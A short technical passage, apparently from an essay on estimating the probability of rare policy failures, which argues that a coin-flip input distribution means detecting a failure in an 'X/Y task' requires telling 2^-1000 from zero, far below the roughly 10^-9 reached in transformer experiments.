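The estimate still depends on which inputs the tester considers. If the tester draws them from the agent's hypotheses, even a perfect estimate of 10⁻¹² provides little information about how the policy would behave in a world outside the class. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the system could encounter. For an agent that sees one bit per turn, choosing each bit with a fair coin is broad enough. If some sequence of bits would lead a deterministic policy in the X/Y task to play Y within its first thousand turns, the probability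 that it does so is then at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. To detect every such failure, an estimator would have to distinguish 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ from zero, but the transformer experiments only involved probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹.
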